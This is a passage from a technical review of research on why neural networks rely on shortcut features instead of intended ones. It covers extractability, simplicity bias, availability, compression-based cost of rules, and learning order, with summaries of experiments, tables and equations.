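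For each of the 20 resulting pairs of features, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models on about 2,000 sentences, up to 50% of them counterexamples. Four of the models were pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and the fifth was an LSTM with pretrained word vectors. The researchers recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which each model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 0.99. They then calculated the rank correlation between that rate and the description lengths. A correlation of −1 for the ratio would mean that the model always needed fewer counterexamples for pairs with higher relative extractability.

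| Model | Relative extractability (ratio) | Shortcut's description length alone | Intended feature's description length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

When the intended feature was the easier one, the models tended to adopt it without any counterexamples to the shortcut, which fitted the training data equally well. This supports the mildest claim about salience, that learners prefer the more salient of two equally predictive features. The pairs in which the shortcut was much easier support the stronger claim, that learners can prefer a more salient feature even when it is less predictive. In those pairs, models kept using a shortcut that was sometimes wrong instead of a grammatical rule that was always right, even though BERT and T5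 could learn every rule when no shortcut was available.

Relative extractability predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either feature alone, which makes sense if the two features compete. The advantage was large for T5 but negligible for RoBERTa, where the shortcut's description length alone did nearly as well. One likely reason is that the intended grammatical features varied much less in description length than the shortcuts did. For BERT, the shortcuts ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits and the grammatical features from 93 to 443, so most of the variation in the ratio comes from the shortcut. Pairs with more varied intended features would test the relative measure better.

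### How far to trust the correlations

With only twenty pairs, the estimates are imprecise. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.6 to −0.9 for BERT and −0.1 to −0.8 for GPT-2. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the pairs come from just three grammatical rules and are not independent.

The figures also depend on what the researchers measure. When they replaced description length with the area under the validation loss curve, a closely related quantity, the correlation strengthened to −0.81 for T5, weakened to −0.64 for BERT, and disappeared for the LSTM. In a later summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues use the average F-score as the outcome instead of the rate of counterexamples. Relative extractability then correlates with the outcome at 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, so GPT-2 is no longer the pretrained model with the weakest relationship. The direction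 of the relationship is the same throughout for the pretrained models, but their ranking by strength of correlation means little.

The way the team measured description length may also make the prediction easier. They updated the entire model instead of training a probe on fixed activations, so the measure reflects how quickly the same model learns each feature by itself. Because it is often hard to write grammatical sentences that lack the shortcut, they measured the intended feature by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. The fine-tuned model has to make the same distinction to pass the 0.99 threshold. But this overlap does not affect the shortcut's description length, which the team measured on sentences without the intended feature and which predicted a good deal on its own.

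Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes the model's choice of feature. Something else, such as how often a feature matters in ordinary text, could make it both easy to extract and likely to be used. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task to make a feature more extractable, then fine-tuning the model on the ambiguous data.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a similar intervention. The researchers varied how often a certain token appeared in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models to count it on data that also contained a shortcut. The models could not count the token well when fine-tuning began, but those that had seen it often enough in pretraining learned to count it and avoided the shortcut. Because the researchers set the token's frequency themselves,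 a hidden third factor is a less likely explanation. But exposure to the token may affect more than its extractability. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* repeats Lovering's test with rewards in place of labels and also leaves the causal question open.

### Represented early, preferred late

*Learning Which Features Matter* seems to show that a model can represent a feature well without being ready to use it, which would count against the idea that extractability drives reliance. The paper compares 12 newly pretrained versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Each model was fine-tuned on the 20 ambiguous tasks, one of which pairs whether the main verb ends in "-ing" with whether the sentence contains "the".

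Most of the models could learn most of the features from unambiguous training data even after very little pretraining, except for two grammatical features that needed about 100 million words of it. On ambiguous data, however, every model with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface feature. Only the 30-billion-word model showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

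The change was more gradual when the training data included counterexamples. The 1-billion-word models switched to the linguistic feature when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. The 10-million- and 100-million-word models switched between 0.3% and 1%, and the 1-million-word models never completed the switch. In one task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, the public model needed only 10 counterexamples in 10,000 examples to switch.

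This rules out the idea that a model will use any feature it represents, but extractability could still have an effect, because the study only checked whether models passed a test on each feature. A model might pass after 10 million words, while the feature keeps getting easier to extract up to 30 billion. In that case, Lovering's hypothesis predicts the delay, since the linguistic feature has to become easier to extract than the surface feature, not just detectable. Measuring the description lengths of both features in all 13 models would show whether the preference changes when their ratio passes 1.

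Most of the models relied on the linguistic feature rather than sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to the linguistic feature. Both surface features are obvious to a person, so how simple a feature seems is no substitute for measuring how easily the model itself extracts it.

### Easier to extract but less used

Debiasing produces the opposite mismatch. In the usual method, a weak model learns the shortcut first. The main model then trains with less weight on the examples the weak model gets right, which pushes the main model to learn other features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, applied several such methods to BERT and used linear probes to measure how extractable the shortcut was afterwards.

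One shortcut was to treat word overlap between two sentences as a sign that the first entails the second. After ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT was right on 38.9% of test pairs that had complete overlap but no entailment. This fine-tuning raised the compression of the overlap feature from 1.9 to 3.2. One of the debiasing methods raised accuracy on those pairs to 74.0%, so the model relied less on overlap, yet compression rose to 4.9. Strengthening the debiasing within a single method raised compression further.

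The gain in robustness correlated positively with the extractability of the shortcut in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, at 0.29 to 0.76, and negatively in the seventh. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models. On another dataset, SNLI, two methods reduced reliance on overlap without making it more extractable than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer an explanation that distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. Some are irrelevant to the right answer, such as a director's name in a film review. Others are necessary but not sufficient. A reader needs to see the "not" in "not good" to judge the review, even though "not" does not always make a review negative. A model that learns the proper rule has to combine "not" with its context, and a probe can recover the word from that combination.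 A necessary feature should therefore stay easy to extract from a good model, while an irrelevant one can become harder to extract.

They tested this by adding two exclamation marks to some MultiNLI examples, 90% of which had the same label. After ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa, the punctuation had a compression of 47.6. When they balanced the training data so that the punctuation no longer predicted the label, its compression fell to 10.2. Probe accuracy only fell from 100% to 97.7%, another case in which accuracy reflects little of the difference. Word overlap, a necessary feature, had about the same compression after balancing (3.6 against 3.5).

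Joshi and colleagues also deleted each feature from the activations. Deleting word overlap sharply reduced the model's accuracy on difficult examples, while deleting the punctuation made no significant difference. But the explanation does not account for every result, because under one of the debiasing methods the irrelevant punctuation stayed as extractable as before, with a compression of 48.5.

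None of this contradicts the result of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before the model learned the task. After learning, the output layer can give an easily extracted feature a small weight, or use it to cancel a misleading signal, so high extractability in the finished model does not show that the model relies on the feature. A researcher who wants to predict reliance therefore has to measure extractability before the model learns the task.

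### Structure in the data as a whole

Description length must be measured for a specific feature. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, shows how a more general measure can fail. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, where the test data differ systematically from the training data.) The paper measured how well a small language model learned to predict its pretraining data overall. Some researchers use such scores to explain why one dataset gives better results on later tasks than another.

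Li built two artificial datasets. Dataset A had long, highly regular background patterns, but only 10% of its sequences contained the pattern relevant to the later task. Dataset B had simpler background patterns, and 95% of its sequences contained the task-relevant pattern. Li pretrained a model on each dataset, then trained a probe on the task and tested it on sequences with altered backgrounds.

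The general score favoured dataset A in all three runs. Dataset B gave the more accurate probe in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and the probes were almost equally accurate in the third. When both datasets contained the relevant pattern equally often, the score still strongly favoured A, but the average difference in probe accuracy was under 1 percentage point.

The experiment compares datasets and has no pair of competing features, so it is not a counterexample to Lovering's hypothesis. It also used only one small model and artificial data, and its result varied a lot between runs. But it shows that a model can learn a great deal from its data without making a particular feature easy to extract.

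### Linear readability before fine-tuning

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026) provides newer evidence that extractability before training matters. Mehri and Schütze took questions that language models already answer correctly, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model to answer "crab" for Paris and other European places, without explaining the rule, and tested whether it also answered "crab" for Munich.

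Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations for each name. Across 70 relations, this linear readability had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new names in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, the numbers of answers and training names, and how often the names appear in pretraining text. Recall alone predicted accuracy less well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74.

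The models' mistakes are consistent with this. When a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, the researchers translated this back into "Asia" and checked whether the probe had ranked Asia among its top three answers for Munich. The probe's top three included the wrong answer in 21.5% of the errors, against 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the original model's own top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

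Mehri and Schütze use probe accuracy, which fails when every feature reaches 99%. It works here because the probe is weak. The probe receives only 16 numbers per name, often has to choose among many answers, and may be trained on only a few dozen names. In effect, the researchers set the handicap in advance and kept it the same for every relation.

Models in the study could either use the original relation or memorise the answer for each name, so the study does not test a choice between two features that fit the data equally well. Every model reached perfect accuracy on the training names. But when the relation was hard to read linearly, models tended not to learn a rule that carried over to new names, even though no other known feature competed with it. This is relevant to the idea that salience has a floor, but the trend is gradual and does not show a level below which use stops.

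It is also a correlation, and it cannot separate ease of extraction from variance. The 16 numbers are the activations along the highest-variance directions, rescaled so that each has equal weight. A relation encoded in a low-variance direction would score poorly even if a probe with access to all the activations could decode it easily.

### Features learned from a prompt

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* puts the ambiguous examples in the prompt and does not change the model's weights. It gives 16 such examples to two versions of GPT-3, then tests the models on 1,200 conflict cases.

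Both versions usually relied on a review's sentiment rather than its length, its final punctuation mark or the presence of a word such as "food". On pairs of sentences, the version that had not been trained to follow instructions tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned version used the meaning. Neither had a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and the group of people it mentioned.

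The labels in these prompts were 0 and 1. When the researchers replaced them with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long" when the task was to judge length, the instruction-tuned version followed the less natural feature on 55% of conflict cases on average, up from 31%. This gain was slightly larger than the gain from adding examples that ruled out the other feature. The reviews had not changed, so a description length measured on the reviews alone could not have predicted the difference. The words probably gave the model a hint about the task.

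The study does not measure extractability, so it cannot show whether the model's initial preferences follow it. Sentiment may be easier for GPT-3 to extract than a final exclamation mark, or the model may rely on sentiment because people who label reviews usually care about it. Measuring the description length of each feature in the same models, with the 0 and 1 labels, would help distinguish these explanations.

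## Simplicity of the rule and its trade-off with reliability

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training methods to learn simple functions, even when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well. This suggests that a feature's salience can also be measured by how simple a rule the learner needs to predict the label from it. Researchers often cite the bias to explain why large networks generalize instead of memorizing their training data. But if the simplest rule uses a shortcut, the same bias makes a network fail when the shortcut stops working. The simplest rule may also be less accurate than a more complicated one, so it matters how much reliability a learner will give up for simplicity.

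### Ways of scoring simplicity

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy with it. If the feature is a single number, and all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate along the number line in k bands, called slabs, the classifier needs k − 1 pieces. A 7-slab feature is therefore more complex than a 5-slab feature, and both are more complex than a linear one.

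Another score is the size of the smallest network that can compute the feature. A single layer can compute any linear feature but not XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, so XOR counts as harder. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, score the trained network instead of the feature. They call a network simple if its output depends essentially on a few weighted sums of the input values (a low-dimensional projection). This avoids having to define a "feature", but it describes the network only after training, so it cannot by itself predict which feature the network will rely on. A fourth score is the number of bits needed to describe the rule.

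How simple a rule is depends on the learner and the form of its input. Whether a page is in Spanish is a very complicated function of the pixels in a scan, but it may be a linear function of a language model's activations.

### Networks that ignored half of each image

Shah and colleagues built images by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

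To measure reliance, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that the replaced half carried no information about the label. About half of the resulting images are conflict cases. Randomising the digits reduced the accuracy of all four architectures tested to chance, while randomising the photographs changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence.

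They got the same result with artificial data that had one linear feature and many 5-slab features. A network relied only on the linear feature even when there were 249 perfectly predictive slab features. When the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the others were 7-slabs, networks used only the 5-slab, so their reliance on a feature depended on how simple it was relative to the others.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). The training data had a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and d − 2 dimensions of noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the linear feature were roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, which had barely moved from their starting values. This holds even if the linear feature, the simpler of the two, separates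 the classes by a much smaller margin than the slab feature does.

The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, 10% of the examples had ambiguous values of the linear feature, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while every 7-slab feature was 100% accurate. Networks still relied only on the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right, even though Shah and colleagues had tuned the learning rate, batch size and other settings for the best validation accuracy. The networks got 98.4 to 99.9% of the training examples right, more than the linear feature allows, so they had apparently memorised some of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the slabs. Averaging several networks did not make them use the complex features, nor did adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes.

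These results strongly support the claim that a learner can rely on a more salient feature instead of a more reliable one. They do not show that a feature needs some minimum salience to be learned. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks learned the slab features to 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. The networks had not relied on the photographs or the slabs because a simpler feature was available. The datasets were also designed to contain a large difference in simplicity, so they show how extreme the bias can be but not how often it is that extreme in ordinary data.

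### Features that an untrained network already encodes

Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), looked for a measurement that could predict, before training, which feature a network would rely on. They generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained linear decoders on the upper layers of networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A decoder on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, identified colour with perfect accuracy.

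They then trained networks on images in which two of the features predicted the label perfectly. In the trained networks, colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two were paired. The order was the same as in the untrained networks, both in AlexNet and in the more modern ResNet-50. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label.

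This measure takes little compute, and taking it before training avoids circularity. But two comparisons among three features are little evidence for a general rule. In these image experiments, Hermann and Lampinen also measured what the trained networks represented, which can differ from what the networks relied on.

They tested reliance directly with lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy, linear feature and the other half an XOR feature. The XOR feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the reliability of the easy one from 50% to 100%. They measured reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. A five-layer network used the XOR feature when the easy one was unreliable, but it already preferred the easy feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time, compared with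 90% for XOR. The easy feature was again easier to decode before training. The small training set of 256 examples may have contributed to this result, for reasons covered under the compression theory below.

### Recovering the ignored half

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the joined digits and photographs and got networks to use the photographs. The method treats simplicity as low rank. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and a low-rank matrix has only a few strong ones. Yunis assumes that the strongest directions encode the features the network uses most.

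Yunis trains a four-layer network in repeated rounds. After each round, the method records the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and restarts training from new random weights. It then removes all the recorded directions from the weights and from every update, so the network has to solve the task without them.

Yunis measured reliance by swapping the car and truck photographs while keeping the labels fixed. This caused almost no errors in the early rounds, as in the original study, but caused errors on more than 70% of images in later rounds. Swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of images at first and less than 50% later. Pictures of the first layer's strongest directions show how reliance shifted. The directions initially looked like detectors for 0 and 1, then like detectors for finer and finer curves in the digits, and they responded much to the photographs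 only after that.

The intervention therefore makes the simple feature unusable instead of removing the preference for it. Its drawback is that error on ordinary validation images rose as the networks came to depend on the photographs. The networks' internal representations changed less than their behaviour did. A linear probe separated cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy using five networks from early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9 percentage points) using five from late rounds.

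Two alternatives failed on the same images. One made each update orthogonal to a single vector containing all the weights. With so many dimensions, updates can easily meet that constraint without changing what the network learns. The other was Muon, an optimizer designed to make more use of weaker directions. Yunis's method shows that a learner can use the ignored half, but it failed on larger image networks, so it is not yet a general remedy.

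### Separating availability from reliability

Hermann and colleagues designed data in which they could set the salience and the predictivity of two features separately. Availability is their word for salience that is built into the data. For each example, they draw a number z_s for the shortcut and a number z_c for the intended feature. If the label y is +1 or −1, each number has an average of yμ and a standard deviation of 1, and the feature's answer is the number's sign. Its predictivity is then

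$$\rho=\Phi(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A μ of 1.28 makes a feature right 90% of the time, and a μ of 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time. In the main experiments, the two numbers also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

The network receives 100 input values that mix the two numbers:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the features' scales. A larger scale can represent a feature with a wider range of values or one that is repeated across many inputs. The other form of availability is nesting, where the researchers pass a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. The learner then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

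They measured reliance on an evenly spaced grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, which includes many conflict cases. With the network's answers ŷ coded as +1 and −1, it is

$$\text{reliance}=\frac1n\left(\Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Bigr|-\Bigl|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Bigr|\right)$$

A reliance value of 1 means the network uses only the shortcut, −1 means it uses only the intended feature, and 0 means it uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

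Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance makes a large difference. If both features are right 90% of the time, the optimal classifier weights them equally and has a reliance of 0. If the shortcut is right only 85% of the time, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5 times as much weight, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a shortcut bias of 0.5 would then have a reliance of about −0.17, so it would use the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does but would still use the intended feature more.

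Hermann and colleagues report that when the ratio of scales was high enough, networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One example network they plot has a bias of 0.53, which would be too small for an outright preference if its shortcut was right 85% of the time. The clearest cases of networks preferring a less reliable feature outright are still the 95% linear feature and the 80% easy feature in the two 2020 studies.

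The shortcut bias grew with the number of network layers when the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the intended feature and was right 85% of the time. With equally predictive features and a scale ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear networks. Networks were also biased towards the shortcut when both features had the same scale but the intended one was nested under extra layers.

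This evidence is stronger than a correlation between salience and reliance because the researchers set the salience themselves. Multiplying a feature by 64 does not change the information it carries about the label, so scale must have caused the change in reliance.

### Why linear networks seem to escape the bias

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks theoretically, using the neural tangent kernel. In this approximation, a very wide network predicts the label of a new input from that input's similarity to the training examples, as measured by a function called the kernel. For this data, the prediction under each kernel can be written as a sum of a few basic functions, called eigenfunctions.

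Let a₁ and a₂ be the two features' scales, and let x₁ and x₂ be their values after scaling. The linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with any influence, so its prediction is proportional to

$$f(x)\propto a_1\mu_1x_1+a_2\mu_2x_2$$

To test for bias, the researchers change a feature's scale slightly, recalculate how much of each eigenfunction the prediction contains, and measure how closely the new prediction matches the old one, ignoring differences in overall size. If there is only one eigenfunction, the prediction can only grow or shrink, so the match stays perfect whichever feature they rescale. They conclude that linear networks are unbiased.

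Their approximation to the ReLU kernel has two eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes how they are mixed. The effects of rescaling the two features first differ in the ninth derivative, where the difference has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and μ. If the features are equally predictive, the one with the larger scale always has more influence. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, the less reliable feature needs about 1.24 times the other's scale to have more influence.

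A difference that first appears in the ninth derivative indicates the direction of the bias but little about its size. The derivation also assumes almost no noise and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler quadratic function. In a simulation with 50 training examples from each class, the actual ReLU kernel gave the same pattern.

The result for linear networks is compatible with the earlier finding that linear probes can follow the feature with the larger shift. The linear prediction above is that of a difference-of-means probe, so when the features conflict, it follows the one with the larger shift, which here is the one with the larger product of scale and μ. The theorem shows that this predictor is equally insensitive to both features on one particular test, not that its decision boundary ignores scale.

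Another reason the linear networks had little bias is that Hermann and colleagues trained them to minimise squared error. A least-squares classifier without a penalty ignores scale, as does the optimal classifier used for comparison, and a linear network approaches the least-squares solution with enough training. A penalised logistic probe may not ignore scale, so a probe can follow scale even if it is linear. The ReLU networks were biased even though they were also trained to minimise squared error, which shows that nonlinear units add bias.

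### Availability in images

The researchers repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. They varied the circle's area to change its availability. ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle had four times its original area, the network was biased towards it even if the circle was less predictive than the square.

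They then used photographs of birds from Waterbirds. The type of bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background matched the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. They found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the label was whether someone had rated the face attractive and the shortcut was whether the person was smiling.

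The team changed the availability of the background by enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background, turning the background grey, blurring it or adding noise to it. Each change made networks rely more on the bird. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. The effect also appeared when they trained only the output layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, which amounts to a linear probe on the network's activations.

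These experiments are also causal, but what they changed is less certain. Blurring a background makes it less conspicuous, but may also make it a worse predictor of the label, because land becomes harder to distinguish from water. The experiments with lists of numbers do not have this problem, so they are better evidence for an effect of availability alone.

### The cost of a rule in bits

None of these results gives a rate of exchange between simplicity and reliability. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose one by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset, a sender can first describe a rule and then send whatever the rule leaves uncertain. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the shortest expected total message. Leaving out the uncertainty that no rule could remove, the cost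 of a rule p is

$$C(p)=L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per label, compared with a sender who knows the true probabilities. The first term is paid once, while the second grows with the dataset. A simple but unreliable rule is therefore cheaper for small datasets and a complicated but reliable one for large datasets.

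Suppose a shortcut rule takes 60 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the intended rule takes 530 bits and is always right. Even when used optimally, the shortcut leaves an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label.

| Training examples | Total cost of the shortcut rule (bits) | Total cost of the intended rule (bits) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 + 94 = 154 | 530 | Shortcut |
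| 1,000 | 60 + 470 = 530 | 530 | Tie |
| 5,000 | 60 + 2,350 = 2,410 | 530 | Intended |

In general, the crossover comes at

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{intended}}}$$

If the shortcut were right 99% of the time, it would leave only 0.08 bits per label, and the crossover would rise to about 5,800 examples. If it were always right, there would be no crossover. The theory therefore predicts that networks trained on the joined images will keep using the digits however many more images of the same kind they see.

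The theory can also explain why the network relied more on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time than on an XOR feature that was right 90% of the time. Used alone, the easy feature leaves about 0.25 more bits of uncertainty per label, or 65 bits over the 256 training examples. The theory therefore predicts this result if the XOR rule takes at least 65 more bits to describe. With ten times as much data, the XOR rule would have to take about 650 more bits for the theory to predict the same result, so repeating the experiment with more examples would be a simple test.

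### Predicted and observed crossovers

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on the task of judging whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In their first scenario, the digit's shape determined the label, while its colour matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour is the simpler feature, so the theory predicts that networks will rely on colour with few examples and on shape with many.

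In the second scenario, more data makes the network less robust. The images came from two equally common sources, or environments, in which the colours had opposite meanings, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also added a column of black and white pixels to each image, showing one of 50 patterns used only in that environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment and therefore what its colour meant. The theory predicts that networks will move from shape to this more complicated rule as the dataset grows, and would then fail in a new environment. Networks can therefore end up relying on shape, the intended feature, only at intermediate dataset sizes.

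To predict the crossovers, the researchers measured each rule's description length with online coding, counting only the loss above the network's final loss. For each measurement, they shuffled every feature in the data except the one being measured. They then trained new networks on the original data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see how much accuracy depended on it. They recorded the dataset size at which accuracy began to depend more on one feature than on the other.

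Across different levels of reliability and different numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed crossovers had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, since it can occur even if every prediction is off by the same factor. As the theory predicts, networks switched away from colour sooner when it was less reliable, and away from shape later when there were more patterns.

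This is one of the most precise predictions of feature choice in this literature, and the researchers measured simplicity separately from the contests they were predicting. But they tested only small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on images 32 pixels wide. Description lengths take a lot of compute to estimate because each point on the learning curve requires training a network from scratch. The prediction is also less surprising than it may sound, because a rule's description length measures how quickly the same type of network learns that feature alone. Predicting the crossover from a score that does not involve training the network would be a stronger test.

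The theory considers only rules that use separate sets of features, so it predicts sudden switches. The real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while near the crossover. When several features are each partly reliable, the rule that needs the fewest bits overall may combine them permanently. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could reduce the number of bits a complicated rule needs, because the model already contains part of it. This would fit the finding that RoBERTa needed a great deal of pretraining before it relied mainly on grammatical features, but they did not test any pretrained models.

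### Strength multiplied by correlation

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for when a shortcut dominates early in training. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of the training examples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. The shortcut dominates if

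$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

The factor 2α − 1 is the correlation between the shortcut and the label in a balanced dataset. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The intended feature has no such factor because in this model it always agrees with the label. To dominate, a shortcut that agrees with 95% of the labels needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature, while one that agrees with 60% needs to be 5 times as strong. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, the stronger feature dominates however small the difference.

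Fazla and Hashemi prove that, when the condition holds, the network's average output favours the wrong label for a period at the start of training, for every example where the shortcut disagrees with the label. The proof covers a simplified model of the data and, like the argument about ReLU networks, uses the neural tangent kernel. As an illustration, they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average output on images of land birds on land, for the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much faster than the output for the bird.

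The condition leaves strength undefined, except that it is never negative. It therefore describes how reliability and salience combine, but it cannot predict the outcome of a contest between particular features until someone measures their strengths in another way. Unlike the compression theory, it does not include the size of the dataset, and it concerns which feature dominates first, so a network that meets the condition may still learn the intended feature later.

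## The order in which features are learned

A feature that dominates early in training may not dominate in the finished model. If early dominance usually lasts, researchers could use learning order as another measure of salience and predict which feature the model will rely on from the first few passes through the data.

### Ways of measuring order

The most direct method is to save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one on conflict cases. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use a closely related score. They code the model's answer and the feature f(x) as +1 or −1, then average the product over data in which the two features are independent:

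$$\text{correlation with } f=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\,\mathrm{sign}(h(x))\bigr]$$

Here h(x) is the model's output. The score is 1 if the model always follows the feature and 0 if its output is unrelated to the feature.

A network can also represent a feature before the network's output depends on it. To detect this, Qiu and colleagues freeze all but the last layer at each checkpoint and retrain that layer to predict the feature. They count the feature as decodable from the first checkpoint where this succeeds.

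A third measure uses layers instead of training steps. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, attach a simple classifier to each layer, which labels an input by looking up the training examples with the most similar activations. The prediction depth of an input is the layer at which this answer settles:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\min\{\,k : \hat y_k(x)=\hat y_i(x)\ \text{for all } i>k\,\}$$

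where ŷ_k is the answer at layer k. Averaging over a dataset that contains only one of the features gives a depth for that feature. This is an indirect measure of order, which assumes that early layers learn the easy features and settle first.

### Why a stronger component comes first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derive the order in which a linear network with two layers of weights learns features. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent components. Each component links one input pattern to one output pattern, and its strength s is how strongly the two are associated in the training data.

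For a single component, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned u = ab of the component, and the remaining error is s − ab. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab)$$

The constant τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

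$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{2u(s-u)}{\tau}$$

Growth is slow while u is small, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. The time needed to grow from u₀ to u is

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}$$

Stronger components grow faster because s is in the denominator. Starting at u = 0.01, a component with s = 3 takes about 1.3τ to reach 90% of its final size, while one with s = 1 takes about 3.4τ.

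| Time | Strong component (s = 3), share of final size | Weak component (s = 1), share of final size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 6% | 3% |
| 1τ | 57% | 7% |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% |
| 4τ | 100% | 97% |

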